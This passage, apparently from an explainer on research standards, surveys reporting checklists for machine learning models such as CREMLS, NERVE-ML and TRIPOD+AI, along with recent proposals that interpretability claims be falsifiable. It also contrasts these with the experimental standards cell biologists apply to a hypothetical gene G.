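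More specialised standards have followed. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* combines earlier medical checklists, and all the journals published by JMIR have adopted it. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* (Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2025) covers neural engineering. Some researchers working on problems like gene G already follow such guidance. *Transcriptomic Profiles Carry Most of the Multi-Omics Signal for Drug Sensitivity Prediction* reports its methods under TRIPOD+AI, another medical standard. The researchers selected features using only the training part of each split.

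Standards for explanations are so far mostly proposals. *Position* (2026) suggests that reviewers of explainability papers ask whether the claims are falsifiable and were tested against the model's actual behaviour. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and think many current ones fall short. In one case they describe, researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activity during chats to find a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to generalise when the model read ordinary web text. A similar test for gene G would check whether an explanation drawn from one hospital's patients also holds for another's.

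These proposals would make explanations of models more trustworthy, but they are standards for claims about models. Cell biologists already have standards for the claim that G causes the response, and a referee would ask for the experiments with the restored gene and the unrelated edit whether or not a model had suggested G.
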